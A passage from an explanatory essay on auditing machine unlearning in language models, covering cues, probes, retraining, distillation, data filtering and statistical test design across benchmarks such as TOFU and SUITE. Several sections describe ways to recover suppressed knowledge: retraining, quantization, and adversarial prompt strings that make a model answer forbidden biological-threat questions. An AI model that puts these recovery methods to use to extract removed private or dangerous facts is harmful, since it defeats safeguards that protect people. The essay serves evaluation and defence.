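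The reanalysis of *BLUR* gives the idea less support. For Harry Potter, the three sets had similarity scores of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18, and unrelated texts of similar length share some letters by chance. If filler text works about as well as a description of Harry, the simplest explanation may be that the suppression was fragile and almost any further training disrupted it.

### Does retraining reinstate a cue?

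Yoon and colleagues traced the TOFU effect to the opening words of the answers. During unlearning, the loss on standard phrasing, such as "The author's full name is", grew much faster than the loss on the name itself, so the models had mainly learned not to begin the sentence. Training on other authors' names made the phrasing likely again, and the models then produced the forgotten names.

This resembles the gold rush example. A language model predicts each word from the preceding text, including its own output, so once it has written "The author's full name is", those words act as a cue for the name. Unlearning had kept the model from writing this cue, and retraining let the model write it again. Dinh and colleagues caused a similar failure by swapping a prompt's attention keys.

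A retrieval cue, as Tulving used the term, is present at the test and needn't change what is stored, whereas retraining changes the weights. Retraining may restore a cue, strengthen a weak association or weaken a learned refusal, and the returning answer looks the same in each case. Putting the opening words into the prompt, with the weights unchanged, tests the first possibility. If the name follows, the model needed only the cue.

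Cue reinstatement can't fully explain the results either. It doesn't explain why lorem ipsum would help, since filler text restores no part of an answer about Harry Potter. Refusal-style training was also far more vulnerable to retraining on similar questions than the unlearning methods were, which suggests that retraining the refusal-trained models mostly removed an added response.

### Reading the model's internal states

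A *probe* is a small classifier that someone trains to read information from a model's activations. To look for the Barrington fact, a researcher could run many true and false statements about directors through the model, record the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer, and fit

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}.$$

Training the probe adjusts only $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$, while the model's weights stay fixed. If the probe then scores "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'" higher than the same sentence with a wrong title, the activations may contain information that is missing from the model's answers.

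The probe may have learned the answers itself instead of reading them from the model's activations. An activation in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe with that many inputs can generally fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 examples. A high score on the training statements is therefore no evidence that the model stores those facts, and researchers have to test the probe on facts it hasn't seen.

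Even then, the probe may have learned a general pattern. A probe for birthplaces could learn that Italian-sounding names go with Italian cities. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this kind of problem. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same type of probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. If it does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

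For unlearning, the reference model is a more direct control. Suppose a probe identifies the right title for 60% of the forgotten directors in the unlearned model. If an identical probe gets 58% in the reference model, nearly all of the first probe's accuracy comes from patterns unrelated to the forgotten facts. If it gets 25%, the unlearned model's activations contain something that the reference model's don't.

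Models appear to encode facts that they don't state, even without unlearning. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared right and wrong answers to the same factual questions on three open models. They scored each answer first by the probability the model gave it and then with a probe on the activations. The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones more often, and on average it revealed 40% more knowledge than the models' outputs did. For some questions, the probe favoured a right answer that the model never produced in 1,000 attempts.

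Those probes were given each candidate answer, so they tested something closer to recognition than recall. A model may encode that an answer fits a question without having any route from the question to that answer. Wang, Niu and colleagues used the Jacobian lens in 2026 to search for supporting facts. This method avoids the problem because it decodes activations without being given an answer. But a name can appear in the decoded activations merely because it is related to the subject.

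A failed probe doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on models after RMU, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing on the WMDP questions. But in the *TRIAGE* experiment, retraining another model restored 27 points of accuracy. We would expect both results if RMU garbles the activations but leaves much of the knowledge in the weights, because a probe can detect only what reaches the layer where it is attached.

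A successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. To test this, researchers can change the activation along the probe's direction $\mathbf{w}$ and see whether the model's answer changes. This is the closest counterpart to shining light on engram cells, and it needs the same control, a change of equal size in an unrelated direction.

### Removing knowledge rather than hiding it

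Resistance to relearning lets us compare unlearning methods that look equally good on ordinary questions. *BLADE* (2026) shows how much resistance to relearning and performance on ordinary questions can differ. On the easiest TOFU task, a judge model scored how much of the forgotten material remained, giving the paper's method 0.01 and NPO 1.23. The method still did worse after one pass of training on the forget set. This is a severe test because the training data contained the answers. Without a reference model, we can't tell how much of the decline came from recovering old knowledge and how much from new learning.

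Changing the forget set can make unlearning harder to reverse. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions about authors' names in many ways before applying gradient ascent. Unlearning then raised the loss about equally on the phrasing and the names, instead of mostly on the phrasing. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining on other authors' names no longer brought back any of the forgotten ones. The model also did better on the retained authors, with an average score of 0.31 instead of 0.16. But the retraining questions resembled the reworded forget set much less than the original one, so the failure to recover the names may partly reflect resistance to one kind of retraining.

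*Distillation* trains one model to imitate another's outputs. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used it to help a model that accepts images forget visual facts. Retraining the model on 20% of the forgotten data raised its accuracy on the forgotten questions only from 29.3% to 30.6%, though larger shares of the data raised it more.

A more thorough version discards the old weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, suppressed a capability in one model and then trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate it. The new network learned the suppressed model's behaviour without access to whatever its weights still held. Retraining the new network to recover the capability was much harder than retraining the suppressed model. They also tried adding noise to the old weights before distillation. On small language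 and arithmetic tasks, this was as robust as training a new model on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. More noise gave more robustness but required more training to repair the damage.

A new network trained to imitate the suppressed model's outputs can still learn a fact if those outputs contain it, perhaps in response to an unusual question.

The surest way to keep a fact out of a model's weights is never to train on it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the subject. By that measure, they were more than ten times as resistant as models with the safeguards developers usually add after training. There was no noticeable loss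 in their general abilities.

A filtered model is in effect a reference model, so it relearns the filtered material about as slowly as a model learns it for the first time. This makes it a good standard for the other methods. Filtering is much less useful to someone who asks a company to remove a fact from an existing model, because the company would have to repeat the training. Filters also miss documents, and a model can deduce some facts from what remains. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

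## Designing an audit that covers every route

An auditor has to plan the tests before unlearning starts, because afterwards it is too late to find out which questions the model used to answer or to keep some kinds of question out of the training. The auditor also needs an explicit claim to test, because "the model has forgotten what Daphne Barrington directed" could mean several things.

### Stating the claim

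Lizzo and Heck propose that benchmarks test three levels. *In-distribution forgetting* means the model fails the benchmark's own questions. *Access-path generalization* means it still fails when the questions change form but keep their meaning, as in a paraphrase, translation or different script. *Adversarial recoverability*, the most demanding level, is whether specially constructed prompts, extraction attacks or retraining can recover the information.

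Reversed questions and questions that require deduction from related facts don't quite fit the middle level, because they ask for something different. The auditor should therefore name them separately in the claim, and also state who might try to recover the facts and what those people can do. A chatbot user can only write prompts, but anyone can retrain a model whose weights the developer has published.

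A testable claim might be that someone with 100 attempts at each question can recover at most one percentage point more of the facts from this model than from the reference model. The auditor should set these numbers before seeing any results, or they will be tempted to choose a limit the model already meets.

### Building the grid

Next, the auditor asks the original model about every fact by every route and records the answers. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a credible set of tests should likewise check that the model had the target knowledge in the first place.

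The results form a grid with a row for each fact and a column for each route. Routes can differ in direction, wording, language, answer format, reliance on related facts, and surrounding context, such as a few unrelated questions asked first. After unlearning, the auditor fills in the same grid for the unlearned model and the reference model. The invented totals below cover 200 facts like the one about Barrington and assume the engineers trained only on forward questions in English.

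| Route | Original model | Unlearned model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, new wording | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Forward, in Spanish | 80% | 31% | 2% |
| Forward, after three other questions | 95% | 9% | 2% |
| Reverse | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Multiple choice | 97% | 44% | 33% |
| Through related facts | 60% | 12% | 11% |

The Spanish route leaks badly and the added context leaks a little. The reverse row is not evidence of removal, because that route did not work before unlearning either. On multiple choice, the reference model gets a third of the answers right from clues in the options. After correcting for this with the earlier formula, the unlearned model can still recognise about 16% of the facts. The last row shows hardly any leak, since the reference model gets nearly as many answers right as the unlearned model does, by guessing or deduction.

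Two directions, five languages, three answer formats and two contexts already make 60 kinds of question. It makes sense to start with routes that differ from the ordinary question in only one respect, then sample some combinations. A leak is easier to interpret when only one thing has changed. Qian and colleagues, whose multi-step questions are mainly in English, say they have not tested the combination of multi-step reasoning and another language.

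### Keeping some routes out of the unlearning data

If engineers train on every route in the grid, a good score may show only that the model has learned to fail those questions. The auditor should therefore keep some types of route out of training and use them only in the test. They serve as independent probes, as the cue "monkey" does for banana.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues built a test called SUITE on this principle (*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, 2026). One of its four topics is the 1986 Challenger disaster, for which they took 25 facts. Direct questions name the topic and ask for a fact, reverse questions state the fact and ask for the topic, and indirect questions ask for the fact without naming the topic, such as how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. The training data includes direct and reverse questions but no indirect ones. Each question has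 15 variants, and different language models wrote the variants for training and for testing. A fact counts as forgotten only if no variant reveals it.

Peleg and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on either SUITE or an older dataset whose test questions only reword its training questions. The table shows the share of the 25 facts that the model still revealed. All columns but the last are for the older dataset.

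| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Reverse, trained on SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% | |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 96% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0% | 12% | 8% | 0% |

RMU would have ranked among the best methods in an audit that used only direct questions, but indirect questions recovered most of the facts. With NPO, the model still answered nearly every reverse question correctly until the training data included such questions. SUITE also changed the retain set, so adding reverse questions may not account for all of the improvement.

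The reverse questions also have a flaw. One asks which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and a model could answer "Challenger" without knowing the number because the rest of the question identifies the disaster. Leaks on 92% of the reverse questions therefore don't show that 92% of the separate facts survived. Reversed questions about 25 different directors would be a cleaner test, since each would need its own answer.

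### Refusing, guessing and not knowing

A model that fails a question may lack the fact, decline to give it, or have suffered general damage. To test for damage, the auditor needs questions that resemble those in the forget set but are about something else. One such question in SUITE is how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Gradient ascent with a retain term cut the model's score on these questions from 36% to 6%, so part of the method's success on the Challenger facts may have come from the model's trouble with that form of question.

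To detect refusal, the auditor can do what Philip Higham did with people and require an answer, for example by starting the reply with "The work she directed is called". The auditor can also offer refusal as an option. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found that a model unlearned with NPO scored 26% on four-option questions about biological threats, close to chance. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, a nearly uniform response that wasn't visible in the near-chance score. This still doesn't establish that the knowledge survived, because the same model produced gibberish when it had to answer freely.

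An auditor who asks the same question many times can easily underestimate the effect of guessing. A chatbot normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so repeated attempts give different answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers to each TOFU question from small Llama models and had another model check whether any answer implied the true one. The table shows the estimated share of questions with at least one such answer.

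| Model | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 89% |
| Reference | 17% | 62% |
| NPO | 21% | 75% |
| RULE, the paper's own method | 0.1% | 4% |

A reference model that had never seen the authors "leaked" 62% of the answers in 128 attempts by guessing, so only 13 of NPO's 75 points are evidence of remaining knowledge. RULE's 4% is impressive if the aim is to prevent disclosure by any means, but it is far below the reference model's score. Someone who noticed the unusually low score could infer which authors the developer had tried to remove.

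A reference model rarely exists for facts from a model's original training. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) excludes scores that need one from its experiments because they are impractical for now. An easier substitute is a set of comparable facts that the model never learned. In *H2DF*, Yao (2026) uses matched examples from outside the training data to set how unlikely an answer should be after unlearning. An auditor could invent facts about directors in the same style and count how often the model's answers match them. Yao warns that a poorly matched comparison set gives the wrong standard even if it is large, and that matching the losses doesn't certify removal.

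An audit's results also depend on how answers are scored. Many benchmarks use ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one in the same order. A wrong answer can therefore score higher than a right one that is worded differently. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses the term *spurious unlearning* for models that score near zero on the usual measures but still give the information in other words. Singh and colleagues compared scoring methods with human judgements on 360 questions. ROUGE scores matched the human judgements poorly, while scores from a language model acting as judge matched them almost perfectly.

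### Counting leaks

Suppose each of six routes leaks 5% of the facts. If they all leak the same facts, 5% are exposed in total. If the leaks are independent, the share of facts that leak by at least one route is

$$1-0.95^6 = 26.5\%,$$

and if no fact leaks twice, it is 30%. An average over the routes is 5% in every case. The auditor should therefore report the share of facts that leaked by any route, along with the figure for each. In SUITE, for example, an unlearning method called PDU left 5 of the 25 facts open to direct or indirect questions and 6 open to reverse questions. Together, these routes revealed 9.

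A clean result also has a margin of error. If the true leak rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no leaks in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

$$r_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If none of 300 trials reveals a leak, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is about 1%. With the 25 facts of a SUITE topic, the limit is 11%, so a perfect score there is compatible with a leak in one fact out of nine. Rewordings add less evidence than the same number of new facts. If the 300 trials are 15 wordings of 20 facts, and the wordings of each fact succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 20 trials and the limit is 14%.

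Repeated sampling has a similar effect within a single question. An answer with a probability of 1% will probably not appear in one attempt, but it appears at least once in 100 attempts 63% of the time. An auditor who has drawn $n$ answers, $c$ of them leaks, can estimate the chance of at least one leak in $k$ attempts with Reisizadeh and colleagues' formula:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

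The estimated chance of at least one leak in $k$ attempts is one minus the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no leak. With 2 leaks in 200 answers, the estimate for 10 attempts is 9.8%.

These numbers depend on the sampling settings. Many systems exclude unlikely tokens with a setting called *top-p*, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$. On TOFU, leaks hardly increased with more attempts when $p$ was 0.2, but rose steeply when $p$ was 1. An audit that uses only a low $p$ is therefore weak evidence about a model whose users can choose their own sampling settings.

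A large grid also produces false alarms. If an auditor compares the unlearned and reference models on 60 routes and treats every p-value below 0.05 as a leak, about three routes will be flagged on average even if the models do not differ in knowledge. Retesting each flagged route with new wordings will remove most of these false alarms.

### What a high p-value leaves open

Maini and colleagues take a high p-value in the TOFU test as a sign of "strong forgetting", but failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. A test with few questions detects only large differences, so a smaller test is easier to pass.

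In TOFU, the largest gap $D$ that passes at 0.1 shrinks from about 0.27 on the smallest task, which has 40 questions, to 0.12 with 200 questions and 0.09 with 400. A model with a gap of 0.2 would therefore pass the smallest task and fail the other two.

A fixed threshold can also produce opposite verdicts from nearly identical results. In Lizzo and Heck's results for Llama 3, unlearning in native-script Hindi failed on romanized Hindi with p = 0.0896, while unlearning in romanized Hindi passed on English with p = 0.112. If each model answered 300 questions, as assumed earlier, these p-values correspond to gaps of 0.102 and 0.098.

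An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The auditor chooses the largest acceptable difference between the models, then presumes that they differ by at least that much. The models pass only if the data rule this out, which usually means that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the chosen margin.

Suppose the margin is five percentage points and both models answer 10% of the questions correctly. With 300 questions each, the interval for the difference between them runs from about −4 to +4 points, so the unlearned model passes. With 40 questions each, it runs from about −11 to +11, so the audit is inconclusive. Having too little data no longer makes a pass more likely. A model that suppresses too much also fails, as in the TOFU test.

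Choosing the equivalence margin requires a judgement about harm that statistics can't provide. A five-point margin might be acceptable for song titles but far too wide for home addresses. Equivalence on one set of questions doesn't establish equivalence on other routes, so the auditor needs a separate test for each route.

### Asking every fact twice

An average can't show whether the same facts leak by different routes. Kahana had the same problem studying forward and backward recall in people, and solved it by testing every pair twice and comparing Yule's Q for same-direction and opposite-direction tests. With small changes, his design works for language models.

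The auditor needs an unlearned model that still answers a fair share of the questions, and facts that the original model could retrieve by both routes. The auditor asks two forward and two reverse questions about each fact, in separate conversations. The two questions for a route must differ in wording, because a model that always picks the most likely token will answer identical questions identically. Asking a question doesn't change the model's weights, so the first test can't provide the practice that Aenugu and Huber found in Kahana's data.

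Here are invented results for 200 facts. Every question has a success rate of 50%, so averages would show no difference.

| Pair of questions | Both right | First only | Second only | Both wrong | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two forward wordings | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0.88 |
| Forward and reverse, model X | 78 | 22 | 22 | 78 | 0.85 |
| Forward and reverse, model Y | 55 | 45 | 45 | 55 | 0.20 |

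In model X, changing the direction of a question affects which facts survive only slightly more than changing its wording. Most facts that survive in one direction also survive in the other, as we would expect if both routes use the same stored material. In model Y, a fact's survival in one direction barely predicts its survival in the other, which suggests separate storage. If the two reverse wordings also agree with each other, noise in the reverse answers can't explain the low agreement between directions.

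Several other factors can make the result misleading. Well-known facts may survive by every route because the model saw them often, which raises Q even if the directions are separate. Comparing facts with similar exposure in training, or similar probabilities before unlearning, reduces this problem. If the model refuses whenever Barrington is mentioned, that would also link the two directions, because her name is in one question and in the answer to the other. Lucky guesses weaken every correlation. If unlearning has left almost no right answers, the cells are too small to interpret.

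The design shows whether two routes fail together, but the auditor needs other evidence to learn why. A high Q could also come from two separate copies that unlearning weakened equally, and a low Q could come from separate blocks on a single stored fact.

SUITE's totals allow a rough version of half the comparison. For PDU, 5 of the 25 facts leaked through direct or indirect questions, 6 through reverse questions and 9 through any route, so 2 must have leaked both ways. If the two kinds of leak were independent, 1.2 facts would leak both ways on average, compared with 5 if they overlapped completely. A sample of 25 is too small to distinguish shared from separate storage, but a larger version of the same test could.

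### What the benchmarks cover

None of the main benchmarks covers the whole grid.

| Benchmark | Routes it tests | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Questions about fictional authors, with rewordings | Other languages |
| Multilingual TOFU | The same facts in five languages, two of them also in Latin letters | Other changes of route |
| WMDP | Multiple choice | Answers without options |
| RWKU | Nine attacks, including reversed, translated and multiple-choice questions | A reference model |
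| UGBench | Reworded and reversed questions, aliases, related facts | A reference model free of the real facts |
| SUITE | Direct, reverse and indirect questions in many wordings | A reference model, and more facts per topic |
| Qian and colleagues' benchmark | Several kinds of multi-step question, recovery attacks | Other languages |

Peleg and colleagues write that RWKU's reverse questions are not tied to specific facts, so a right answer shows that the model can still identify the person, but not which fact it retained. WMDP measures whether a model can answer questions about dangerous subjects, not whether it can help someone cause harm.

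Peleg and colleagues prefer real facts to invented ones because real facts are entangled with everything else a deployed model knows, but this leaves them without the reference model. An auditor can use invented facts to measure guessing and real ones to test the knowledge that someone wants removed.

Researchers have known for years that these tests are narrow. *Position* (2024) warned against generalizing an unlearning result beyond the questions in the evaluation, and argued that popular benchmarks encourage developers to fit their methods to those questions. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) notes that standard scores still rely on ordinary questions and don't directly measure whether adversarial prompts can recover the facts.

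### Testing the scores themselves

In 2025, researchers began to test the scores as well as the methods. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) trained 30 small models on data that included the facts about 20 TOFU authors and 30 on similar data without those facts. It measured each score's *faithfulness*, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen model with the knowledge above a randomly chosen one without it, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

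They also took about 400 unlearned models and retrained those that a score had classed as successful. If the facts returned faster than the reference model learned them, the score had probably been too generous. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) repeated both tests with more scores and 150 unlearned models in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They also marked a score down if it changed too little after retraining, so the two columns on retraining are not directly comparable.

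| Score | Faithfulness, 2025 | Retraining, 2025 | Faithfulness, 2026 | Retraining, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The truth ratio, which TOFU's main test uses, is very good at distinguishing a model that learned the facts from one that never did. But models that pass by this measure often relearn the facts suspiciously fast. *Extraction strength*, which did best overall in 2025, measures how much of the answer a model has to see before it can complete the rest. It therefore supplies the opening words that many unlearned models have only learned not to write.

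High faithfulness is limited evidence that a score will work in an audit, because the 60 models used to measure it either learned the facts normally or never saw them. An auditor has to judge models that learned the facts and then went through unlearning. The retraining test includes such models, and most scores do worse on it. The evidence also comes mainly from TOFU and from models with about a billion weights. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has since extended the same two tests to models that accept images.

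### When the auditor has the weights

An auditor with access to the weights can test for stored facts that no question in the grid retrieves. The test that takes the least compute is *quantization*, which rounds the weights to fewer digits, as companies often do to make a model cheaper to run. Singh and colleagues cite work in which this alone brought back knowledge after several unlearning methods. Rounding adds no information about Barrington, so the result is easy to interpret.

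Retraining is more powerful but harder to interpret. Following Yoon and colleagues, the auditor should give the unlearned and reference models the same number of steps, test both after every step and compare their best results. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show why the reference model is essential. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the fictional authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although it had never been trained on them. Without a reference model, an auditor would have mistaken this improvement for recovered memory.

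Prompts can also supply information. One attack searches for a 100-token string that, placed before a forbidden question, makes a model answer it. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, more than the roughly 1,430 needed to encode the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions. To test whether a string does carry answers, they trained a small model on the answers until it overfitted, found a string that worked on it, and gave that string to the model as it was before this training. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers across, or it may have helped the model use knowledge it already had. Either way, the auditor should run the attack on the reference model too. Feng and colleagues also suggest limiting and disclosing how much information an attack may add.

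The question format can determine the result even when the attack is strong. With a similar string, an unlearned model chose the right letter on 53.9% of the questions about biological threats, but was right only 26.3% of the time when it had to write out the answer. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend a table of leaks by format, which is one part of the grid.

Lee and colleagues propose a way to look for the fact inside the model without further training. They run a TOFU question and its answer through the unlearned model, copy the activations at one layer into the original model, and let the original finish the computation. If the original can still predict the answer, the copied activations must contain what it needs. Let $\Delta_l$ be the fall in the answer's average log-probability after this swap at layer $l$. The same swap with the reference model's activations shows how far it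 falls when the knowledge is truly absent. The share erased at that layer is

$$e_l = \frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{reference}}},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The *Unlearning Depth Score* averages these shares and gives more weight to layers where the reference swap does more damage. It had a faithfulness of 0.97 and scored 0.90 on retraining, the best overall result of the 20 scores in the comparison.

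In one refusal-trained model, decoding each layer directly into words suggested that the answer "historical fiction" was 80% erased, but the depth score was only 0.21. At layer 13, for example, the two falls were 0.299 and 1.299, a share of 0.23. The refusal training had apparently changed the form of the activations enough to make direct decoding unreliable, but the original model could still use them.

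The score also varied by question type. Another refusal-trained model averaged 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but less than 0.05 on questions with other answers, such as names and titles. An average over all questions would have hidden this difference.

Without a reference model, an auditor can use the falls for the unlearned model alone. This ranks unlearning methods almost identically, but no fixed score then means "as ignorant as a model that never learned it". The test also depends on a cue, since it starts from a particular question and supplies the earlier words of the answer. A high score for the forward question in English doesn't rule out a leak in reverse or in Hindi, so the auditor would have to repeat the test for those routes.

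### Routes that nobody listed

Nobody can list every possible question. Testing on types of route held back from training shows how well forgetting extends beyond the training data, but there are few types to hold back. If six held-back types show no leaks, then by the earlier formula up to 39% of all types could still leak. That figure assumes the six are a random sample of the routes people might try, but someone who wants the information will search for routes that work. Maini and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that, in certain situations, nobody can verify unlearning even with a record of the whole training process.

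The best argument for a fixed benchmark is the amount of work that an audit of every route takes. With 200 facts, six types of route, 15 wordings, 100 samples and three models, the auditor has to collect and mark 5.4 million answers. People who know the languages also have to check the translations. A fixed set of a few hundred questions is small enough to run after every change to a method, and it lets different groups compare their results.

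Lizzo and Heck accept that wider testing takes more resources, but reply that a fixed benchmark then shows only success on that benchmark. They also recommend that developers state which routes they have tested. This seems right, because a developer choosing between two versions of NPO can reasonably rely on a few hundred questions, but someone who wants their address removed needs to know whether the test included Spanish, reversed questions and retraining.

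An auditor needs to test every route only if the model keeps passing. One confirmed leak beyond the agreed limit is enough to refute the claim, so the auditor can start with the routes that are easiest to test, move on to those most likely to leak, and stop when the model fails.
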